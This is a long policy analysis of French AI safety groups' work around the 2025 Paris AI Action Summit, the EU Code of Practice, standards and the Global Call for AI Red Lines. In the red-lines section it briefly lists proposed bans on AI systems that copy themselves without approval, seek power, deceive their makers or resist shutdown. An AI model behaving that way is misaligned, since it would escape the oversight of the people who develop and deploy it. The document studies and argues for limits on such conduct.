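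Officials could waive the conditions under pressure, and INESIA may not yet have enough people to run the tests quickly. But the timing is unusually good. In early December 2026 nobody had decided how to divide the cost of the €50 billion plan, so the first agreements could still include conditions. Macron also leaves office in 2027, and Mistral will need to persuade his successor that it deserves the same support.

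## Preparing for the February 2025 Paris summit and responding to its agenda

The Paris summit gave French safety groups a rare chance to influence an international decision in France. The first two summits in the series had concentrated on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, planned to develop proposals on severe risks for discussion before the French summit, and leading developers were to publish their safety frameworks by then. CeSIA was about two months old at the time of the Seoul summit and had until February to prepare for Paris.

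### What the safety groups wanted

CeSIA prepared for the summit mainly by bringing people together. It co-organised a symposium in Paris, where the three speakers were Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; and Dan Nechita, who had worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament. CeSIA reported that all the panellists were interested in "red lines", limits that no developer may cross. The organisers had picked the speakers, so their interest was weak evidence of what governments would accept. CeSIA also published an opinion article on red lines with Bengio's support.

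In January and February 2025, CeSIA held the Turing Dialogues, a series of round tables on AI governance, as an official side event of the summit. The official label gave busy people a reason to accept an invitation, but CeSIA was competing with many other events. Anne Bouverot, the president's special envoy for the summit, told a parliamentary committee that the week would include about a hundred, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025).

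Several organisations outside France wanted the summit to address risk thresholds, beyond which a developer must add safeguards or stop. In Seoul, the companies had promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them, as the law firm Freshfields explained in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each company could therefore choose a threshold that its models were unlikely to reach.

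The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wanted governments to remove that freedom. Its *AI risk thresholds* asked them to agree on international standards, as they do for nuclear power and aviation, and called the Paris summit the ideal place to start. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, made the more modest request that governments invest together in model evaluations and agree on when a developer must carry them out before release. The Future of Life Institute (2024) sent the organisers interim and then final recommendations, and held safety events in Paris. CeSIA was working with the OECD on how to express thresholds as numbers. The organisers received fairly consistent requests from experts, and these followed directly from what governments had promised in Seoul.

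### The consultation and its eleven citations

The main official channel for such requests was a public consultation run by five organisations: the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, Sciences Po's technology and global affairs hub, the French Digital Council, the participation platform Make.org and The Future Society. It was open from 18 September to 15 November 2024, according to *AI and Democracy*, Make.org's announcement. Citizens could propose ideas and vote on other people's. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports that part separately. The Future Society led the consultation of experts, which drew more than 200 contributors from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific bodies on five continents, according to its *Citizens and Experts Unite*.

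CeSIA's count of eleven citations in the final expert report is hard to check, because the published summaries list recommendations without crediting any contributor. The summaries also don't show which of CeSIA's ideas the report used. Other contributors made similar claims. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, announced in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* that it had contributed expertise on auditing and transparency. With so many contributors, a dozen groups could truthfully claim to have helped shape the same recommendation.

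Whoever deserves the credit, safety did well in the consultation, which was open to everyone. The coalition presented the results on 9 December at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. Make.org's *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* lists five priorities. The first included an international scientific panel on AI risks, and the second included clear thresholds for oversight and a public report card on whether companies had kept their commitments.

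The summit's final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, shows how far governments took up each priority.

| Consultation priority | What contributors proposed | What governments put in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | A scientific panel on AI risks; a larger role for civil society and the Global South | Renewed support for a UN scientific panel that they had already agreed to create |
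| Safe and responsible AI | A report card on companies' commitments; thresholds for oversight | A sentence noting the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits |
| Education and work | A global education initiative; a task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
| Environment | A public ranking of models by sustainability; mandatory efficiency standards | An observatory on AI's energy use |
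| Public interest | A shared initiative and a charter for public-interest AI | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI |

The summit produced new institutions for public-interest AI, jobs and energy, though seldom the ones contributors had asked for. On safety standards, it only acknowledged promises that companies had made nine months earlier. Bouverot thanked the citizens who had taken part and said she was glad they were calling for action, because action was the summit's aim, but she did not commit to any of their proposals.

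### Who set the agenda, and when

The organisers chose the summit's themes before the consultation opened in September 2024. Macron had put Bouverot in charge of the summit in March, and five working groups had been working on five themes since the summer, according to AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists the themes as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Contributors to the consultation could still suggest what to do under each theme, but they were too late to influence the choice of themes. The consultation may therefore have had as little influence on the governments' plans for public-interest AI as it had on their silence on thresholds.

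Safety was part of other summit themes rather than a theme of its own. It came mostly under trust in AI, which Guillaume Poupard, a former director of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, led for the organisers. Some of it also came under global governance, whose working group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it had met for seven months to look for points of consensus and map the needs of AI governance. The map included safety frameworks, alongside technical standards and ethics guidelines. Members of the group could argue for thresholds over many meetings, whereas contributors to the consultation submitted a written text.

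Diplomats had also practically finished the statement before the summit began. EU governments received the text on 5 February for approval by written procedure, in which they vote without meeting. All had approved it by 19:09 the next day, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). On 7 February the Council's staff circulated the text "to be adopted" in Paris as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and noted only a minor change to the title.

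The newsletter Transformer had leaked a draft of the summit statement in the week before the summit. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and that the final text was identical to the draft. Safety advocates had time to complain after the leak, but not enough to find a government willing to reopen the negotiations.

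### Three declarations

Paris differed from the earlier summits most clearly in what the governments signed. The Seoul column combines the leaders' declaration, the ministers' statement from the following day and the companies' commitments.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Ten countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
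| Named risks | Deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; possibly "catastrophic" harm | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | Threats to reliable information; inequality between countries; market concentration |
| Evaluation | Safety testing by developers; better metrics and more public expertise | Joint proposals on severe risks before the next summit | Nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities |
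| Company commitments | None, but developers bear "a particularly strong responsibility" | 16 companies promise published frameworks with thresholds | Governments note the earlier commitments and add none on safety |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, was not binding either, and its signatories mostly promised to study risks and cooperate. But it described the dangers clearly enough for an official to cite it in an argument with a colleague. The Seoul leaders' declaration, reproduced by the Australian government in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), already placed innovation beside safety, so the change of emphasis had partly begun before Paris.

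The Paris statement has three sentences on safety. In them, governments agreed that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety, praised the two earlier summits, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information and working on transparency. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Some signatories probably still worried about these risks, since 22 of the 58 countries had also signed at Bletchley. Diplomats often drop contentious subjects when they need agreement from China, France, India and dozens of other countries.

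### The safety report and the promises from Seoul

The organisers could have given safety a prominent place by featuring the International AI Safety Report, which Britain had commissioned at Bletchley Park with the support of more than 30 nations, including France. About 100 experts wrote the 298-page report, according to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. They disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and presented a range from slow to extremely rapid progress. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, emphasised in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* that the outcome would depend on the choices of societies and governments. The heads of government at the summit would have been a suitable audience for that message.

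Instead, the report got a side event while corporate executives had the main stage, according to Transformer. Governments did not mention it in their statement. In AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, one participant found Bengio's report somewhat out of step with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". The participant also recalled a former Chinese ambassador to Britain joking that it was too long to read. The complaint about length is fair, but Bengio could have summarised the report for the leaders in ten minutes.

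Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Transformer also accused Bouverot of dismissing existential risks as "science fiction", though it did not say where she had done so. She may have been blunter elsewhere, but her remark to deputies on 5 February was milder. Answering a question about investment and cybersecurity, she said that people who understand AI and experiment with it come to see that it is not science fiction but a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. She did not mention extinction. Even this remark was unhelpful to safety groups, because it suggested that experience with today's tools is enough to judge the dangers of more powerful ones.

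The commitments that companies had made in Seoul fell due at the time of the Paris summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lists sixteen developers, including Mistral, as signatories, and the British government added more names on 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same title. The deadline had some effect, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, among others, published frameworks in the days before the summit. This was probably the best safety result connected with the Paris meeting, though other governments had set the deadline in Seoul.

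Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI complained in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, that the summit programme left out any follow-up from the companies. That is true of the main programme, but participants did discuss the subject elsewhere. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that speakers in one session said voluntary reporting had produced patchy results and legislation might be necessary. Cohere, one of the companies doing the reporting, was among those who described the problems.

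Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD also brought experts together at the summit to discuss risk thresholds. SaferAI took part, alongside Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Safety groups had asked for this discussion, and the right people attended, but it produced a blog post rather than a commitment because none of the participants could commit a government.

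The summit had no session in which leaders publicly asked each company whether it had kept its promise. Such a session would have been awkward for the hosts, because Mistral had not published a framework. No evidence shows that the organisers left it out to protect Mistral, though they had little reason to include it. After the deadline passed, a civil society group checked the companies itself and released a Seoul Commitment Tracker, which the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) later cited. Journalists can use such a tracker, but it does not oblige chief executives to explain the gaps in public alongside political leaders.

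### Macron's investors, Vance's speech and the missing signatures

Macron closed the first day, 10 February, with a speech to investors and entrepreneurs. The official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), is almost entirely about growth. He said the €109 billion of promised investment matched the scale of recent American announcements, relative to the size of the two countries. He was about right, since the sum is roughly €1,600 per person in France, while OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project is roughly $1,500 per American.

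Macron argued for building data centres in France mostly on the strength of its electricity supply. He said France gets more than 75 per cent of its power from nuclear energy and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. That would run about ten one-gigawatt data centres for a year. Alluding to Donald Trump's slogan about drilling for oil, he said France had no need to drill and investors could just "plug, baby, plug". The government had identified 35 sites for data centres.

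Macron also announced that Peugeot and Citroën had reached an agreement with Mistral, urged European companies to buy European, and promised to simplify regulation in line with the rest of the world. He promised to protect copyright, human creativity and children, and left regulation for the leaders to discuss the next day. He did not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The audience were there to invest and would not have expected him to discuss biological weapons at length, but this was the speech in which he explained what the summit was for, and he called it a chance to choose France and Europe for AI.

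The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, went further the next day. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He criticised European regulation of technology companies and warned governments against partnerships with authoritarian states. He also said American workers should have a central place in AI policy, which Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* welcomed.

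Neither the United States nor Britain signed the statement, apparently for almost opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. These questions were probably about threats such as cyberattacks rather than military AI, because a footnote in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) limits the text to civilian uses, as at earlier summits. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris, so it was objecting to this text rather than boycotting the meeting.

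Davies (2025) noted in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that the United States did not give an exact reason for not signing. The new administration had rescinded its predecessor's AI safety measures in January and was hostile to international regulation, so it is much more likely to have disliked the language on inclusion, sustainability and global governance than to have wanted tougher words on safety. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said countries had not signed because the text was weak. His explanation fits Britain's reasonably well but does not fit Vance's speech.

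Four other Bletchley signatories also did not sign the summit statement: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. If the drafters avoided contentious risks so that every country would sign, they failed to win over the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers.

### Was a wider agenda a mistake?

Bouverot gave the organisers' case most fully in her appearance before the deputies. She wanted to make AI concrete by showing how people used it in health, industry, education and work on the climate. She admitted to a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She also described problems that the earlier summits had largely neglected. Workers would need training as their jobs changed. Data centres would need a lot of energy, and a new coalition would measure how much. A foundation would fund open data and tools in the public interest, with €2.5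 billion over five years, according to the committee's chairman.

Inclusion was the strongest part of this case. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the summit that most developing countries were being left "out in the cold" and warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 36 had not been at Bletchley Park, including Senegal, Cambodia and Uruguay. Nine countries, including Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and Morocco, were founding members of the public-interest platform. A government with few computers and no AI developer can reasonably consider access to AI more urgent than tests of American models. Civil society groups had also complained in Seoul that companies dominated discussions of AI safety, according to Computer Weekly.

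The deputies' questions also gave the organisers some support. Twenty members of the committee questioned Bouverot and two other speakers, one of them from Google France, about jobs, energy, sovereignty, racial and sexual bias, and the Chinese model DeepSeek. No member asked about loss of control, biological weapons or the promises companies had made in Seoul. Google's representative came closer to these subjects when he said his company kept its most powerful model closed so that it could control how people used it. The morning at the National Assembly would have confirmed any impression Bouverot had that elected politicians cared more about work and energy than about extreme risks. But she also had the answers to the consultation, in which participants had asked for strong governance of AI.

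Critics argued that the organisers had dropped a task that nobody else would take on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead, the risks of AI and the economic changes to come. Tegmark said the declaration was a step backwards for international cooperation. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described a turn to "boosterism" that left the risks unchanged. Transformer published the angriest criticism, which was occasionally careless. For example, it described Cédric O as a co-founder of Mistral, although he was an early adviser and shareholder.

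People concerned about more immediate harms were also dissatisfied. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement did not deal adequately with real-world risks, and that the summit should have said more about unequal access to computing. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, welcomed the energy observatory but thought "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing without an agreed definition. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute in New York and attended as delegates, wrote in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that the summit should have promoted a public-interest vision, but that the race for AI was about to push that vision aside in favour of narrow industry interests.

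This second group of critics, who worked on jobs, inclusion and the environment, also thought that investment had pushed their subjects aside. That makes it hard to argue that safety simply lost to these other concerns. Both they and the safety groups distrusted the companies' own accounts, so they could have jointly asked for companies to report on their promises.

The organisers could have widened the agenda without neglecting safety. With a week, about a hundred events and several main sessions, they could have given an hour to Bengio's report and the Seoul promises while taking very little time from the future of work. Public First's *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit* argues that forces at work since Bletchley shaped the outcome more than French diplomacy did. This convincingly explains why the United States did not sign the summit declaration, since no French envoy could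 have changed Trump's mind about regulation. But France set the programme, so it was responsible for leaving Bengio's report to a side event.

### The groups' reaction

Campos and Touzet published the clearest response from a French safety group. They called the summit a successful fundraiser and a setback for managing global AI risks. They feared an "AI safety winter", in which governments lose interest while developers' systems become more powerful and investment speeds up. The investments they listed included the French announcement, Stargate, $137 billion from the Bank of China and €150 billion from a group of European companies.

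They were more hopeful about what might come next. Side events had shown progress in risk management research. The first drafts of the EU's Code of Practice contained promising rules for frontier models, and the president of the European Commission had proposed a European research council for AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Britain's refusal to sign also encouraged them, because they thought it meant Britain might defend the legacy of Bletchley and form a bloc with the EU on managing AI risks. This was optimistic, as Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days, and its stated objections to the Paris text were as much about national security as about safety.

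Campos and Touzet also proposed two tracks for future summits, one to continue Bletchley's work on frontier AI and the other to discuss the benefits of AI with a larger group of countries. They credited the idea to a recent Oxford report, probably *The Future of the AI Summit Series* by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues. Charles Martinet, one of the lead authors, was from CeSIA, and his co-authors, who included Bengio, came from Oxford, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and elsewhere. If so, CeSIA had helped to develop a proposal that SaferAI then promoted.

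The two-track plan would help by letting a smaller meeting discuss dangerous capabilities in detail, without its hosts having to choose between that discussion and a session on education. But the smaller meeting could become easy to ignore if presidents attended the large event, with its investors and cameras, and sent junior officials to the small one. Developing countries might also object to a group of rich states deciding on risks that affect everybody.

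Campos and Touzet suggested a separate forum in case governments refused two tracks. Their precedent was the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power during the Cold War. By their account, countries came for the benefits, and contacts between experts later made it easier to talk about risks. The comparison is helpful, but it partly supports Bouverot, who also wanted to attract many countries by talking about useful applications. Also, governments controlled nuclear technology in 1955, whereas government scientists meeting in 2025 could not discuss the most advanced AI systems in much depth without private companies' cooperation.

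Other allies kept working on the consultation's results. The Future Society, Renaissance Numérique, Wikimedia France and others had held an official side event on 11 February about giving civil society more influence over AI governance. According to Renaissance Numérique (2025), the event was the first stage of a survey on priorities, which again covered risk thresholds and companies' accountability for their promises. The organisations had proposed both ideas, but governments had left them out of the statement.

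### What the preparation gained

CeSIA and SaferAI gained a lot of access. CeSIA spoke to public bodies and companies, took part in the official consultation and had its round tables on the official programme, while SaferAI joined an expert discussion with two of the largest developers and the European regulator. Such contacts can be useful for years, especially to organisations that few officials had heard of in 2023. But many other groups had access in Paris too. Civil society groups were due to provide one-third of the summit's participants, according to the OECD, and DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025) argued that the hosts would have done better to engage with them more directly.

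CeSIA also gained citations, by its own count. Neither group has shown that it got any wording into the summit statement, which lacks the red lines and thresholds they cared about most. They also cannot take credit for the frameworks that companies published before the summit, because those followed from the deadline set in Seoul. The creation of INESIA, which the government announced ten days before the meeting, is a more plausible success, but others may also have contributed to it.

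CeSIA deserves little blame for this. It was a few months old when the organisers chose their themes, and better-known organisations with more money did no better. Amodei and Bengio did not get what they wanted either. Still, CeSIA put a great deal of effort into the consultation, where it could most easily get a hearing. Consultations attract small groups because anyone can contribute and the resulting document might cite them. But because they are open to everyone, an organiser can welcome every contribution and adopt none of them. The envoy's team, the working groups and the diplomats who negotiated the text decided what the leaders would discuss.

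A group that wants to influence another summit should first find out who writes the programme and the declaration, and when. In Paris, this would have meant seeking one of the ten civil society places in the governance group by the summer of 2024. The group could then have made a small request that was hard to refuse, such as half an hour for the Seoul signatories to report to the leaders. By January 2025, the best remaining chance was to persuade a friendly European government to insist on adding one sentence to the declaration, such as a promise to name the companies that had missed their deadline. EU governments approved the text on 6 February, while CeSIA's official round tables were still going on.

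## Working through EU rules and international red lines

After the Paris summit, CeSIA took part in writing EU rules and led an international campaign for red lines, while SaferAI continued its work on risk management standards. CeSIA had started most of this work before the summit opened, so the summit did not prompt most of it. Still, CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a significant shift from safety towards adoption, which gave groups that wanted binding rules good reason to try elsewhere.

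Before the summit, CeSIA was already commenting on the EU's Code of Practice. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requested written feedback by 15 January 2025. CeSIA had also published its article on red lines and raised the idea at its symposium. In *Announcing CeSIA*, also written before the summit, it said it might expand its focus internationally afterwards.

The summit probably did affect the timing. One of the campaign's organisers recalled that some of the team had expected to finish the appeal within ten days of the summit, but it took more than seven months. If governments had agreed on red lines in Paris, CeSIA could have worked on enforcing them instead of asking for them again. But nothing in these events suggests that a better result would have kept the group's work within France.

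### How the Code of Practice came about

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it doesn't explain in detail how. The Code of Practice provides that detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Companies that refuse to sign still have to obey the law, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can prove their compliance in other ways.

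Nine experts ran the three working groups on safety, according to *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). Yoshua Bengio was one of them, as was Markus Anderljung of the British research centre GovAI. A fourth group handled transparency and copyright. Over about ten months, the experts published three drafts and a final version, collecting comments on each draft before rewriting the text.

Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the code. They did not all have the same access. Campos said that developers had more than ten workshops of their own, in addition to the written rounds. Some of this difference was unavoidable, because only the developers know how they train and test their models.

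The text changed considerably between drafts. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), on which participants could comment until 30 March 2025, contained two commitments for every provider and 16 more for providers of the most powerful models. It dropped numerical performance indicators and tightened the reporting duties instead. The final version of July 2025 has ten commitments on safety and security. The duties themselves began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later, or two years later for models already on the market.

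### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory must follow its safety and security framework throughout a model's life. Under the chapter, every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers previously chose which risks to cover. Campos said that some covered persuasion and others cyberattacks, and that perhaps only Google DeepMind had covered all the usual risks.

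Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Under the Code, it would have to do roughly the following:

1. It identifies the risks, including through open-ended testing for dangers that nobody has listed yet.
2. It describes how harm could come about, for example how a criminal group might use the model to shut down a hospital.
3. It tests the model and estimates the risk. A range is enough at first, such as a 1 to 10 per cent chance of an attack of a given size.
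4. It compares the estimate with the level of risk that it has declared acceptable.
5. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going further.
6. It sends a report on the model to the EU AI Office by the time of release, then watches for misuse and reports serious incidents.

Campos thought the second and third steps would change the most. Companies often named a danger without describing any scenario, so outsiders could not debate whether the thresholds made sense. He also believed some developers estimated probabilities internally but kept them private for fear of bad publicity. Under the Code, the regulator receives the estimates, but the public will probably not see them.

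The security requirement is also demanding. A developer has to protect a model's weights against theft by anyone short of a state, including its own employees. Campos contrasted this with Anthropic's own security standard, which the company can change itself, unlike the Code. Anthropic removed some insider threats from that standard ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It said it had changed its view of the risk, but Campos suspected that it had also not been ready.

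Under the Code, if a developer shows that its largest model is safe and applies similar safeguards to two smaller ones, it has little extra to do for the smaller models. Some of the Code's drafters had suggested raising the AI Act's computing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ calculations. That would reduce the regulator's workload, but it would probably also exempt a model the size of Mistral Large 2.

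The weakest point is the fourth step, because the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul commitments. The Code requires a framework that reflects the state of the art, so the AI Office can object to a very high limit, but it needs a better limit to point to. CeSIA's research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, argues that companies will set inadequate thresholds by default and that independent experts should propose better ones under the Code's Measure 4.1, which covers acceptable risk. It cites as a comparison the aviation rule that a catastrophic system failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

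### What the French groups contributed

CeSIA certainly took part. According to his OECD profile, *Charles Martinet*, its head of policy had been an independent expert in the drafting process and had earlier worked at the French economy ministry and the European Parliament. Segerie makes a much stronger claim in his CV, where he writes that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds and that its recommendations appear "verbatim in the final draft". If he is right, CeSIA's wording was adopted, a result the French groups rarely claim.

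The published drafts show when a sentence appeared but not who proposed it, so they can't settle the question. Segerie doesn't quote the sentences he means, and checking his account would also require CeSIA's dated submissions. Even if a new sentence in the third draft matched a submission exactly, another of the thousand participants might have suggested the same words. "Final draft" is also ambiguous, since a sentence in the third draft could have disappeared when the safety commitments were cut from 16 to ten.

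Segerie's CV describes his roles generously elsewhere too. It calls him an "OECD AI Expert", whereas his OECD profile, *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*, lists him as an observer in the same network. One of the two may simply be out of date, but the discrepancy is still a reason to see the wording of CeSIA's submissions before counting the Code as a success for the group. CeSIA could easily publish them with the passages that match the Code marked, and would gain a lot from doing so.

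SaferAI's claim is more modest. Campos said the Code had "largely improved upon" his organisation's published risk management framework. Both cover risk scenarios, estimates and limits in much the same order. But as he also pointed out, aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry all arrived at similar steps, and the Code could have borrowed from them directly. The resemblance shows that SaferAI was working on the right problem, but it doesn't prove that the Code copied its framework.

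The more certain benefit for both groups was the useful contacts they made during the process. At least four of the nine safety experts later signed the red lines appeal: Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl. They signed after finishing the Code, so their signatures don't show whose wording they had accepted, but they do mean that CeSIA can reach people who know exactly why each commitment is worded as it is.

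The contract for evaluations on harmful manipulation could have more effect on developers than any comment on a draft. Segerie lists it as the fourth lot of the AI Office's work on the Code, with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, three organisations that study or test AI models, as partners. The work concentrates on risk modelling, the second step above. Manipulation is difficult to model because someone whom a chatbot has slowly talked into a bad investment or a political belief may never know it, whereas a ransomware victim is left with a bill. If the AI Office adopts scenarios that the consortium produces, developers will have to address them. Until then, the contract shows that the regulator values the team's expertise.

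### Standards and the Digital Omnibus

SaferAI also works on technical standards, a slower and less visible route. For high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, the AI Act sets goals and leaves the details to CEN and CENELEC, Europe's standards bodies. Delegates from national organisations, including France's AFNOR, negotiate the text in a joint committee. If the Commission then recognises the standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law, so changing one clause could affect thousands of products.

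SaferAI takes part in this work and in the parallel work at ISO, the international standards body. ISO's standards reach far beyond Europe, but a company can ignore them unless a law or a customer requires them. They also mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself, while the AI Act addresses risks to other people's health, safety and rights. A group that knows both can try to stop European committees from copying an ISO text that doesn't address the risks the law covers.

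Influence is even harder to trace in standards work than in the Code. Standards committees work largely in private, and the published text doesn't record who proposed which clause. The work also takes years. Large companies can pay someone to attend every meeting, whereas SaferAI has to fund the salary from grants, and its donors may prefer quicker results. It therefore makes sense that SaferAI employed an aviation engineer as head of standards, since someone who already knows how certification works becomes useful sooner.

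The European committees fell behind schedule, which became the main argument for postponing the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would delay the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The day before, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany had jointly asked for a twelve-month delay. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 with the Commission's dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

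The delay was reasonable, because companies can't follow standards that don't exist. But it also showed companies that a late standard can postpone a rule they dislike. It gave Mistral and the other signatories of the July 2025 letter part of what they had asked for, but didn't change the duties on general-purpose models.

That exception mattered more to the French safety groups than the delay did. The duties for the most powerful models cover their main concerns, such as weapons and loss of control, and still became enforceable in August 2026. It is unclear how hard CeSIA and SaferAI opposed the delay. They had less to lose from it than groups working on recruitment or policing software, though SaferAI had an interest in showing that standards could arrive on time. Both still have reason to worry that a government that supported this delay could support another.

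### From an opinion article to the United Nations

The EU's rules are legally binding but let each company choose its own limit. The red lines campaign has tried to change that by asking governments to set the limits together.

Chinese and Western scientists had already met in Beijing in 2024 and agreed on red lines for AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* states that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers about any of these. CeSIA brought the idea to politicians and recruited two partners, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded.

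Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week. The text warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that people may find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of it. It asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

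The organisers left out the word "extinction". They said it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and that early readers had found loss of control a more concrete idea. Some supporters in the AI safety movement were disappointed. The choice was probably right, because an official can ask a developer to prove that it can shut a system down, but there is no useful question to ask a developer about extinction in general.

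The list of signatories was impressive, although the organisers have described it inconsistently.

| Where the count appears | Former leaders | Nobel laureates | Signatories in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch press release, September 2025 | 9 "former heads of state or ministers" | 10 | More than 200 people and 70 organisations |
| CeSIA's research agenda, November 2025 | 10 "former heads of state and ministers" | 12 | Over 300 people |
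| Segerie's CV, early 2026 | 10 "former heads of state" | 12 | More than 200 |
| Campaign website, 2026 | 11 "former heads of state and ministers" | 15, counting Turing Award winners | More than 300 people and 90 organisations |

*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) gave the first figures at the launch, and the totals grew partly because people kept signing afterwards. Segerie's description of "10 former heads of state" is wrong, and the accurate list is good enough without the exaggeration. The campaign's main list includes three former presidents, Juan Manuel Santos (Colombia), Mary Robinson (Ireland) and Francisco Sagasti (Peru). Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, was a head of government, not a head of state. The others seem to be former ministers, such as Yanis Varoufakis of Greece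 and Brice Lalonde of France.

Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI were among the initial signatories, as were several people who fund the French groups or advise on their grants, including Jaan Tallinn and Adam Gleave. Their names add little independent support. Signatures from people outside this circle, such as the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, are more valuable, as are those from people who would have to follow the rules. Global Call for AI Red Lines lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The three companies' governments don't have to listen to them, but signatures from people building the technology make it harder to call the idea hostile to technology.

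### What the call asks for

The campaign gives examples of two kinds of prohibition without endorsing a fixed list. Some concern what people do with AI, such as letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or using AI for mass surveillance, and others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without permission. One example, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing any system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

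Enforcement would need three levels. A treaty would set the rules, each government would write them into its own law and punish violations, and an international body would check compliance. The model for that body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.

The call is for working red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign seems less ambitious in its explanation of the next steps, which suggests that by then the UN General Assembly might invite negotiations or a group of willing states might announce them. Starting negotiations within fifteen months is far more realistic. But a minister who did so could claim to have met the deadline, and the signatories could reasonably reply that they had asked for an agreement.

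### After the launch

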